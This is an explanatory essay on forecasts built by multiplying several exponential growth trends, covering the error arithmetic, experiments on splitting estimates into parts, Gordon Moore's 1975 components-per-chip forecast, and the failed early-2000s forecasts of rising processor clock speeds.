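# Forecasts that multiply several exponential trends: their track record in computing, energy, genomics and AI

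## How forecasts that multiply growth rates work, and how they fail

To make a multiplied forecast, a forecaster splits a quantity into factors, extends each factor's past growth into the future and multiplies the results. For example, a company's sales equal the size of its market times its share of that market, so a manager who finds sales hard to predict can forecast the market and the share separately and multiply the two. Technology forecasters have worked this way for at least fifty years. Gordon Moore used this method in 1975 to forecast components per chip, and Biological Anchors and later AI timeline forecasts use it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability.

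The method is appealing because the factors are often easier to study than the whole. However, each factor has its own error, and multiplying the factors carries all of those errors into the total.

### The arithmetic

The weight a parcel company carries in a year equals its number of customers, times the parcels each customer sends, times the average weight of a parcel. If, each year, the number of customers grows by a factor of 1.5, parcels per customer by a factor of 2, and average parcel weight by a factor of 1.2, the total weight grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6 a year. After ten years, the company would carry about 370,000 (3.6¹⁰) times as much weight.

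Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. An order of magnitude is a tenfold change, and the base-10 logarithm of a number counts its orders of magnitude, so it is 1 for ten, 3 for a thousand and about 0.301 for two. If Q = A × B × C, then log Q = log A + log B + log C, so the yearly growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude, also add. The parcel company's total growth rate is 0.176 + 0.301 + 0.079 = 0.556 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 0.301 by a growth rate gives the doubling time, the number of years a steadily growing quantity takes to double.

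| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Ten-year total if this factor stops after year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.5× | 0.176 | 1.7 years | 58× | 32,000× |
| Parcels per customer | 2× | 0.301 | 1 year | 1,024× | 5,700× |
| Weight per parcel | 1.2× | 0.079 | 3.8 years | 6.2× | 122,000× |
| All three together | 3.6× | 0.556 | 6.5 months | 366,000× | |

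The last column shows how unequal the factors are. If parcels stop getting heavier after year four, the company loses six years of 1.2-fold growth, and the total ends up at about a third of the forecast. If parcels per customer stop growing at that point instead, it loses six doublings, and the total ends up at 1/64 of the forecast. Many forecasts predict a date instead of a size. The company reaches the forecast weight one year late if parcels stop getting heavier and seven years late if parcels per customer stop growing, because the factors that are still growing have to make up the gap.

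Writing out each factor's end point is also a quick way to test the forecast. A customer who sends one parcel a month today would send about 34 a day after ten doublings. That is implausible, but the figure of 370,000 alone doesn't show where the problem is.

Splitting a total into factors can improve a forecast when the forecaster knows something about one factor that can't be seen in the total, such as a ceiling, a longer run of data or a reason for the trend to bend. Splitting alone does not improve the forecast. If a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares to the logarithm of each factor over the same years, the slopes add up exactly to the slope of the line fitted to the logarithm of the total, so multiplying the factors' forecasts gives the same result as extrapolating the total.

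Forecasts about computing measure it in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second measure speed. A calculation of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times as large as one of 10²⁴, a difference of two orders of magnitude.

### Two kinds of independence

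Forecasters often call their factors "independent", which can mean two things. Factors have causal independence if one would keep growing at the same rate if another stopped. They have error independence if knowing the forecast error for one doesn't help predict the error for another.

Forecast errors for two trends can be correlated even if the trends are causally independent. The number of customers and the weight of a parcel might have entirely separate causes, but a forecaster who measures both during the same five boom years will probably overestimate both. The reverse is also possible. Suppose that customers send more parcels only because there are more customers to send them to, and that the company has already signed contracts fixing its customer numbers for a decade. Growth in parcels per customer then depends entirely on growth in customers, but the forecaster makes no error about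 customer numbers, so the errors in the two forecasts can't be correlated.

Error independence matters for the width of a forecast's uncertainty. Let σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ be the standard deviations of the errors in three growth rates, that is, their typical sizes, and let ρ be the correlation between two errors. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the summed rate is

σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃.

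The last three terms are covariances, which forecasters drop when they treat the errors as independent. Suppose each rate carries an error of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the errors are independent, the variance is 0.03 and the combined error is its square root, 0.17. If they are fully shared (every ρ is 1), the variance is 0.09 and the combined error is 0.3. If every ρ is 0.5, the combined error is 0.24.

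Over ten years, a growth rate that is wrong by 0.17 orders of magnitude per year puts the total wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 54. A rate that is wrong by 0.3 puts it wrong by three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. These figures assume that the forecaster has misjudged the trend itself, so the error repeats each year. If the errors are instead independent from year to year, they partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of time. After ten years, an annual error of 0.17 then grows to 0.55 (a factor of 3.5), and an annual error of 0.3 grows to 0.95 (a factor of 9).

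Real trends contain both sorts of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the falling costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from data up to a past date and comparing the result with what followed. In the simplest version of such a model, each year's shock has variance K² and is independent of earlier ones. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *t* years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the terms are 10K² and 20K², so two thirds of the variance comes from misjudging the trend,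 and a short history can make a forecast unreliable even when the underlying trend is steady.

Shared errors are also hard to remove. A forecaster could check a trend based on Moore's law, which here means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, against Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods' errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Adding forecasters has a similar limit. The literature review in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits Clemen and Winkler (1986) with the finding that positively correlated forecasts carry less information than their number suggests. By the standard formula, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation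 of one half are worth fewer than two independent ones.

### How a product goes wrong

The formula for the weight the parcel company carries is an accounting identity, so it holds by definition every year, whatever happens to the company. Anyone can write such an identity with any factor. For example, the weight carried also equals the number of bakeries in the city times the weight carried per bakery. That equation is true but useless for forecasting, because the number of bakeries is unrelated to the weight of parcels carried.

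A causal model also includes a claim about what would happen to the other factors if one of them changed. For example, the claim that doubling the customers doubles the weight is causal, and it holds only if the new customers send as many parcels as the old ones. They may well send fewer, since the keenest senders probably signed up early. An identity is always true, so when a forecast built on one fails, the error is in the growth rates the forecaster chose or in the unstated causal model that kept those rates steady.

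The simplest such fault is saturation, where a factor stops growing because it nears a limit. If the parcel company starts with 10,000 customers in a city of 500,000 people and grows 1.5 times a year, its customers would outnumber the inhabitants before the end of year ten. Real growth would slow long before that. On the usual S-shaped curve, the growth rate has already fallen by half when the factor reaches half its limit. The early part of the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so past data are little help in estimating the limit, and other evidence is needed.

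A bottleneck is something left out of the multiplication that later limits the total. Say the company's sorting hall can handle 100 times today's load, and its capacity grows 1.3 times a year. For more than four years the hall doesn't limit the total, and records of past growth give no reason to include it. Once the load reaches the hall's capacity, the total can grow only 1.3 times a year. After ten years the company carries about 1,400 times its original weight instead of 366,000 times. The shortfall appears in the accounts as a slowdown in customers or in parcels per customer, so someone who reads only the accounts could mistake a full sorting hall for weak demand.

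Growth in one factor can also depend on growth in another. If customers send more parcels because there are more people to send them to, then a halt in customer growth after year four stops growth in both factors, and the total ends up 729 times lower than forecast instead of 11 times lower. Factors can also compete for the same money. The company cannot spend the money it uses for larger vans on winning customers, so fast growth in one slows growth in the other.

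Rebound is a case of feeding that matters a great deal in energy and computing. An efficiency gain makes a thing cheaper to use, so people use more of it. For example, fuel burned equals distance driven times fuel per kilometre. If new vans halve fuel per kilometre, a forecaster who holds distance constant expects fuel use to halve. But if cheaper deliveries lead to 25% more driving, fuel use falls by only 37.5%, and a quarter of the expected saving is lost. If driving more than doubled, the new vans would burn more fuel than the old ones did.

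Overlapping gains cause a related error in forecasts of efficiency. Route-planning software might cut a company's driving by 30%, and so might a set of local depots. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives 0.49, a combined cut of 51%. But the software and the depots would eliminate some of the same detours, and multiplying counts those savings twice. A company that adopts both therefore saves less than 51%, even if each 30% figure is correct on its own.

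Last, the rate may be wrong from the start. If parcels per customer had been growing by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 2, the ten-year total would come out 2.9 times too high even if no trend changed. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, warn that forecasters can strongly influence the result by choosing the starting point, often in favor of what they already believe. They advise using the longest series of valid and relevant data.

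### What experiments on splitting found

Researchers have tested since the 1970s whether people estimate a quantity better by splitting it into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 Wharton School students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The other half estimated parts, such as the number of smokers and how many cigarettes each smoked, and the researchers computed an answer from these. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. Splitting was significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers computed from parts. Splitting barely helped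 on the easiest question, which asked for the number of American families.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested that pattern in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They expected splitting to help when the answer was both very large and very uncertain, and they tried it on ten problems with 280 people who answered newspaper advertisements in Oregon. Six of the problems had answers in the millions or billions, and splitting reduced the error on five of them. The typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9 for yearly car accidents, and from 46 to 6.9 for world wheat production. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a median gain of roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing suits ratios better and gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large, though uneven across problems.

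On the four problems with small answers, splitting made the estimates worse three times. It did worst on the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, where the typical error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting failed because people disagreed about each part as widely as about the total, so no part was easier to estimate, and because their errors on the parts were not independent. They had set three conditions for splitting in advance: the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors on the parts do not have strong positive correlations. In their example of a broken third condition, two components that are each 20% too high make the total 44% too high. If one were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the total would be 4% too low.

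Splitting also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who split expected 33%, but 9% did.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, similarly concludes from this work that forecasters should split a problem only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also warns about correlated errors, to which multiplication is especially sensitive. Armstrong, Green and Graefe summarise the review's three experiments, which included 31 highly uncertain problems in total. Splitting reduced the median error ratio by 36% in one experiment, 50% in another and 67% in the third.

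Technology forecasts extrapolate trends over years, and *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, 2005) is the closest test of that. It builds on *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993), which sorted the pressures on a trend into growth, decay, supporting, opposing and regressing. Some series are hard to extrapolate because opposite forces act on them. Highway deaths, for example, rise as people drive more and fall as cars and roads get safer, so the direction of the total is uncertain. Miles driven and deaths per mile each have a clear direction, so a forecaster can extrapolate them separately and multiply the results.

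The 2005 study applied this to 12 yearly series, including car and airline accidents, computer sales and cigarette production, with forecasts up to ten years ahead. Nine at least partly met the study's conditions, which again included being able to forecast the parts fairly accurately. Splitting cut the forecast error by more than half for those nine and made little difference for the other three. There were 800 forecasts according to the paper's abstract and 575 according to Armstrong, Green and Graefe, but they all come from the same 12 series, so they amount to far fewer separate pieces of evidence.

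This result supports multiplied forecasts, but it covers the case where the factors pull in opposite directions. When every factor grows, as in most forecasts of computing, there is no such conflict to remove, and excess optimism biases every factor in the same direction.

The wider evidence for splitting forecasts is disputed. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite 16 earlier studies, all of which found that splitting helped. Error fell by an average of 35% in the eight that measured it. That average covers both multiplicative splits and additive ones, such as forecasting sales by region and summing. Armstrong is a co-author of both reviews and of most of the experiments described here. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared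 split forecasts with a control group. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra judgements tire people out. A commenter on the post adds that people who have to split a question think about it for longer, which may explain part of any gain.

Recent tests on language models have the same problem. They use yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models. Telling a model to break the event into parts or to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities) worsened the score by 0.007 and 0.008 respectively, differences too small to distinguish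 from chance. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that the score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions when an AI system first researched and forecast three to five subquestions. But the system also had the extra research, which was two days more recent, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of splitting the question and having more information.

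### Grading old forecasts

Grading a multiplied forecast after its date has passed means checking the total, each factor, and whether errors in the factors cancelled. Measured in orders of magnitude, the error in the total is exactly the sum of the errors in the factors. If a forecaster expects two factors to grow by one order of magnitude each, and one grows by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, the total is exactly right but the forecast for each factor is off by about threefold. A forecast that was right only because errors cancelled gives little reason to trust the same method next time, unless something links the errors, as when money moves from one factor to the other.

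The choice of forecasts to grade can distort a track record more than the grading does. People often remember forecasts because they came true. If 20 of 100 forecasts succeeded, and people still cite half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the cited forecasts will include ten successes and eight failures. A method that worked 20% of the time will then appear to work 56% of the time. Critics who collect embarrassing predictions create the opposite bias. Famous cases can therefore show how multiplied forecasts fail and how large the errors get, but not how often they fail.

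Selection also affects which trends people forecast. People tend to extrapolate a trend after it has run unusually fast for some years. Part of that speed may have been luck, so the average forecast would be too high even if underlying conditions stayed the same. Hindcasts such as Farmer and Lafond's avoid the bias of memory because a fixed rule produces the forecasts. But Farmer and Lafond still needed cost records for their 53 technologies, and people seldom keep long records of a technology that failed early.

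## Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast of components per chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, such as transistors (electrically controlled switches) and capacitors. The number of components on the most complex chips has grown exponentially since about 1960. This growth is called Moore's law after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded Intel in 1968. Moore first forecast it in 1965 by extending a single line on a graph, and again in 1975 by splitting the growth into three factors, judging each one and multiplying them together. The 1975 forecast can now be checked against half a century of chips.

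### The 1965 extrapolation

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also raises the odds that a defect ruins the chip. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and saw that it had roughly doubled every year. He projected that ten more years of doubling would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers already used.

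The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components by Moore's count. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, or one year early, after growth of about 500-fold. That is a very good result for a line based on six years of data. Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, so the line gives little information about ordinary chips. His 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because he found no product near that limit.

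A year before Moore's article, three executives on a conference panel accidentally produced a multiplied forecast. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on each wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts imply that the whole industry's yearly output would fit on 3,000 wafers and cost $30,000 to manufacture. At the time, Moore thought Knowles's forecast was the ridiculous one. Knowles and Hogan were roughly right, but Haggerty's figure was far too low because of a huge rebound effect, in which gates became so cheap that people bought many more of them.

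### The three factors

Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the newest chips doubled every year, sixteen times in all, from the single transistor with which Moore began his graph to about 65,000. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) asked where this growth had come from.

Chip area had grown by a factor of about 20. Manufacturers had also learned to draw finer lines, and line widths fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Because a component's area shrinks with the square of its width, Moore's fitted trend gave a 32-fold gain in density. Larger chips and finer lines together account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had learned to waste less of the surface on gaps and connections between components, and to shrink the components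 to the smallest size the lines allowed.

| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Moore's view of its future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 20× | 1.21× | 3.7 years | Continues |
| Finer lines | 32× | 1.24× | 3.2 years | Continues |
| Cleverness | 100× | 1.33× | 2.4 years | At most another 4× |
| All three | about 65,000× | 2× | 1 year | Doubling every two years by about 1980 |

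Moore calculated the cleverness factor by dividing the total by the two factors he could measure. For the total, he used the 65,000 components that yearly doubling predicted, but the actual chip had only 32,000. With the actual count, the cleverness factor is about 50, so Moore's figure included the twofold error of the 1965 forecast.

He then looked for a limit on each factor. Larger chips required fewer defects, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to reducing them as long as the effort was profitable. The trend implied a chip 0.3 inches square for 1980, which would fit comfortably on the three-inch wafers then in use. He expected no basic problems with line widths until lines and spaces averaged a micrometre or less, which left room for another gain at least as large as that of the previous fifteen years.

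Cleverness was different because it meant removing wasted space, and the amount of wasted space is limited. The last chip on Moore's graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores each bit as a packet of electric charge and moves the packets along a row of electrodes. It needs no contacts to the components inside the array, so they sit almost edge to edge. Moore doubted that better packing could yield even another factor of four, and he set four as the limit.

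If gains from cleverness stop, larger chip area and finer lines together still multiply the component count by 1.5 a year, doubling it every 21 months. Moore rounded this to two years. He explained in 1995 that he had credited cleverness with half of past progress, although the data suggested about 40%, because he did not trust the data enough to be more precise. He told his 1975 audience that even at the slower rate, chips with several million components could be expected within ten years.

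### The memory chips that never reached the market

Moore's reasoning implied that growth should slow at once, since the CCD had already used up the spare space, but his published curve continued the yearly doubling for about five more years. He explained why two decades later in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit version. He expected those two chips to keep the industry doubling yearly for a while, so he delayed the slowdown in his forecast.

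Neither chip became a product. Around this time, engineers discovered that memory chip packaging gave off alpha particles, which could wipe out the charge representing a bit. CCDs were especially sensitive to these particles. Intel used them to study the fault in other memory chips, and sold no more CCD memories after the first. "I knew too much," Moore wrote in 2006. The slope changed immediately, as his calculation had implied.

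The episode shows how inside knowledge can mislead a forecaster. Moore had a sound argument from the factors but overrode it with facts about particular products. Those facts were true when he used them, but he made no allowance for the chance that a product on its way to market would fail.

### Grading the forecast

Every projection in the table below starts from the 32,000 components of 1975. In the published forecast, the count doubles every year until 1980 and every two years after that. The next column extends only the trends in chip area and line width, at their old rates. The memory chip figures count two components per bit, as Moore did, while the processor figures count transistors.

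| Year | Yearly doubling continues | Moore's published forecast | Area and finer lines only | Largest memory chip | Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 524,000 | 524,000 | 165,000 | 131,000 | 29,000 |
| 1985 | 34 million | 5.9 million | 1.9 million | about 2.1 million | 275,000 |
| 1995 | 34 billion | 190 million | 105 million | about 134 million | 5.5 million |

The memory figures come from several sources. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) dates the commercial 64-kilobit chip to 1979, three years behind the old trend. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments reports in *Future Prospects for Moore's Law* (2004) that memory chips used to quadruple in capacity every three years. At that pace, a one-megabit chip would follow in 1985. The 1995 entry is the 64-megabit chip, which Moore expected to reach the market that year or the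 next.

The published forecast for 1985 was almost three times too high. Chips with "several million components" arrived about three years late, with the four-megabit generation. Splitting the growth into factors still made the forecast much more accurate, since continued yearly doubling would have overshot the 1985 memory chip 16-fold. A forecast using only chip area and finer lines would have come within about 12%. Some of that closeness is luck, because shifting a chip's date by one year changes the comparison by half, but the three approaches differ by much more than that.

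The published forecast was closer for 1995, only 1.4 times too high, because two errors had largely cancelled. Moore had put the slowdown five years too late and made growth after it too slow. Semiconductor Digest calls the forecast "both too pessimistic and too generous". It puts the true doubling time at about 18 months, based on growth of 60% a year that it attributes to Moore's retelling. But Moore's 60% was the share of past progress that came from chip area and finer lines. That share implies growth of about 52% a year and a doubling time of 20 months, close to the rate for memory chips between 1979 and 1995.

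Processors in the 1970s were well below Moore's line. Intel's 8080 of 1974 had 6,000 transistors, when the line was at over 30,000 components. Intel's processors then doubled their transistor counts about every two years to 1985, and the first with several million transistors was the Pentium of 1993. Applying the 1975 forecast to processors would have given the right growth rate but overestimated the number of components by a large factor.

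### The record after 1995

Moore reported in 1995 that chip area and line width had stayed very close to their old exponential trends. But Doering wrote in 2004 that memory chips were quadrupling in capacity every four years with essentially no increase in chip area, one of the factors Moore had relied on. Demand had weakened too. Semiconductor Digest noted in 2003 that no mass market existed for a four-gigabit memory chip, and that processor designers could not yet use all the transistors that factories could make.

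Finer lines made up for much of the loss. Manufacturers had introduced a new generation of technology, with twice the density, about every three years, and around the end of the 1990s they began doing so every two years. The component count kept doubling about every two years, the rate Moore had named in 1975, so the total alone doesn't show that one factor was now growing faster than he had expected and another had stopped growing.

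Moore's 1975 remark that wafers would keep growing fared worse. A colleague at Intel later told him that his trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The industry's largest wafers at about that time were 300 millimetres (12 inches) across.

Doubling every two years from the 8080 gives about 400 billion transistors by 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 processor, has 336 billion, split between two very large pieces of silicon joined in one package. If only one piece is counted, the trend is about two and a half years behind schedule after 52 years. The trend remained remarkably accurate well past the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds levelled off, but this accuracy depends on comparing a small, cheap chip with one of the largest ever sold. Memory makers added another factor by stacking layers of cells. A flash memory from 2022 has 232 layers and about 330 billion transistors on each piece of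 silicon. Moore's calculation included neither stacked layers nor joined chips, so its long-range success is partly due to inventions that replaced the factors he had multiplied.

According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law* article, progress has run slightly below the predicted rate since about 2010, and in 2022 the heads of Nvidia and Intel publicly disagreed over whether the law was dead.

### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

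One reason to discount this record is that chipmakers knew the forecast and worked to meet it. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) reported that some people called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed it as a tool to get other companies to develop the materials and machines Intel needed to keep up the pace. Moore and his associates promoted the law across the industry and helped set up roadmaps that fixed the direction and speed of innovation.

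The American semiconductor industry began its roadmap in 1992, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The roadmap became international in 1998 and continued until 2016. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government drew up the American version. By 2003 about 1,000 people took part. They extended recent trends in hundreds of technical measures 15 years ahead and colour-coded each by the risk that no solution would be ready. A lens maker gains little from a finer lens if the light-sensitive coatings aren't ready for it, so a shared date lets each supplier invest with more confidence that the others will deliver.

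Moore agreed that this mattered. He wrote in 2006 that chipmakers at first paid little attention to their own rhythm, then deliberately tried to continue it. When they saw that everyone was on a three-year cycle, they moved to two years to get ahead of their rivals. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him telling an interviewer that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

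This account fits the 1990s and 2000s much better than the years that test the 1975 forecast most directly. Moore later said he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the forecast when he made it, and the first roadmap came 17 years afterwards. Competition explains the early pace without assuming that companies believed in a law. Memory prices fell so fast after each new generation appeared that late companies struggled to recover their costs. When most American companies were late with the 64-kilobit chip, Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs, reached the market first and took the lead.

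The industry also failed to get several things it had planned. Intel planned two more CCD memories and sold neither. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 1994 roadmap projected 64-gigabit memory chips with 70-nanometre lines by 2010. Manufacturers passed 70 nanometres well before then, but the chips they sold in 2010 held about four gigabits, a sixteenth of the projection. Coordination seems to have sped up the move to finer lines, which engineers controlled, but to have done little for chip area or demand.

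A trend that companies sustain on purpose lasts only as long as they can afford it, and Moore was already worried about this in 1995. A typical production machine had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and factories cost billions. Capital costs were growing far faster than revenue. Revenue could not catch up for long, because even on its existing trend the industry would have made up 1% of world output by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. None of the three factors in Moore's 1975 forecast was financial, but he now expected financial limits to control the rate of progress.

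## Processor clock speeds and the first exascale supercomputer

A chip with more transistors is not necessarily faster. The number of operations a processor completes each second is a product of three factors:

operations per second = transistors × operations per transistor per cycle × cycles per second

The last factor is clock speed, the rate of the regular signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. It is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. Moore's 1975 forecast covered only the number of transistors. Around 2000, chipmakers and the industry's roadmap committees also forecast many more years of rising clock speeds, but the growth almost stopped within five years.

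Growth in one of these factors can slow another. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about 50%, because a single sequence of instructions contains few operations that can run at the same time. Work per transistor therefore fell as transistor counts grew, and designers relied on faster clocks to keep performance growing by more than 50% a year.

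### Dennard's scaling rules

Faster clocks use more power. A logic gate, a small circuit made of a few transistors, uses energy when its output changes, because it has to charge or discharge the wires and transistors connected to it. This energy is proportional to their capacitance C (the charge they hold per volt) times the square of the supply voltage V. If the gate switches f times a second, its power is proportional to

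C × V² × f.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor while keeping the electric field inside it the same. An engineer divides every dimension and voltage by a number, κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. Capacitance then falls by a factor of κ, and the gate switches κ times faster. The IBM team tested the rules by making transistors with a κ of 5, and the electrical measurements closely matched those of the larger transistors after rescaling. Moore had made the same point without the mathematics in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit area.

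The table shows one generation of shrinking with a κ of 1.4, the typical value, and what happens if the voltage doesn't fall.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per gate | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Voltage squared | 0.51× | 1× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Power per gate | 0.51× | 1× |
| Gates per unit area | 1.96× | 1.96× |
| Power per unit area | 1× | 1.96× |

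While voltage fell, each generation of chips had twice as many gates running 1.4 times faster on the same power, so it did 2.7 times as much switching. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so a chip that cannot use more power can do only 1.4 times as much switching. Over five generations, switching at the same power increases 156-fold if voltage falls and 5.4-fold if it stays fixed.

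### Forecasts of 10 GHz and beyond

In December 2000, Intel announced a 30-nanometre transistor. Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* that the company expected to use it within five to ten years in 10 GHz processors with more than 400 million transistors, running on less than one volt. Six months later, Intel (2001) announced a 20-nanometre transistor and forecast processors with a billion transistors and speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007, also running on less than one volt. In 2002, its chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast a 15 GHz desktop chip with a billion transistors by 2010, according to IT World Canada.

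Intel based these forecasts on the speed of its transistors. The 20-nanometre transistor could switch more than a trillion times a second, or about 50 times during one cycle of a 20 GHz clock. That was fast enough, but a processor also has to get rid of the heat from all of its transistors switching together.

AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* extrapolated from Intel's previous processor design, which had started at 150 MHz in 1995 and would end at about 1.3 GHz, a ninefold gain. It expected similar progress to take the new Pentium 4 to between 8 and 10 GHz in five years. The Pentium 4 started at 1.5 GHz and ended at 3.8 GHz.

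The industry's roadmap committees made the most detailed forecast. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016, or about 21% a year (reproduced in Kahng 2002). The previous edition's forecast, from 1999, was more cautious, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*.

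| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Fastest Intel desktop chip so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.5 GHz | 2.3 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2003 | 2.9 GHz | 3.1 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2004 | 3.5 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 4.2 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | | 6.7 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz |
| 2016 | | 28.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz |

The 2001 roadmap's forecasts were too low for the first two years, then too high, by a factor of 3 in 2010 and 6.5 in 2016. For 2005, the older edition's forecast was 9% too high, while the 2001 edition's was 36% too high. The committees had raised their forecast after unusually fast growth, shortly before the growth ended.

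Intel's clock speed forecasts for 2007 and 2010 were about five and four times too high, respectively. Gelsinger was right about transistors, since Intel sold a desktop chip with 1.17 billion of them in 2010. More than 25 years after the first Intel forecast, no desktop processor on sale runs at 10 GHz, and the fastest peak at about 6 GHz.

Some people used the forecasts as data. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, which accompanies a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, plots historical clock speeds up to 1999, followed by the roadmap's forecasts for 2001 to 2016. A reader who assumed all the points were measurements would have seen a 40-year exponential trend.

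### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on and off by lowering and raising an energy barrier. The threshold voltage, which measures the height of the barrier, is roughly the voltage that turns the transistor on. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few cross the barrier even when the transistor is off. This leakage current grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts, according to the National Research Council. Temperature largely fixes that rate, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help.

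Threshold voltages were once about 800 millivolts, and leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply leakage by about 100,000. Engineers couldn't lower the supply voltage alone, because a gate's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. By the 90-nanometre generation, around 2004, leakage had become a significant part of chip power, and both voltages almost stopped falling.

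Dennard and colleagues had warned in their original paper that the current through a nearly-off transistor does not scale with its size, and that designers working at room temperature would have to accept this. This mattered little for the chips of 1974, whose voltage could still be lowered a long way. Forecasters who multiplied the clock speed by 1.4 per generation implicitly assumed that the voltage would keep falling, although there was a known limit to how far it could fall.

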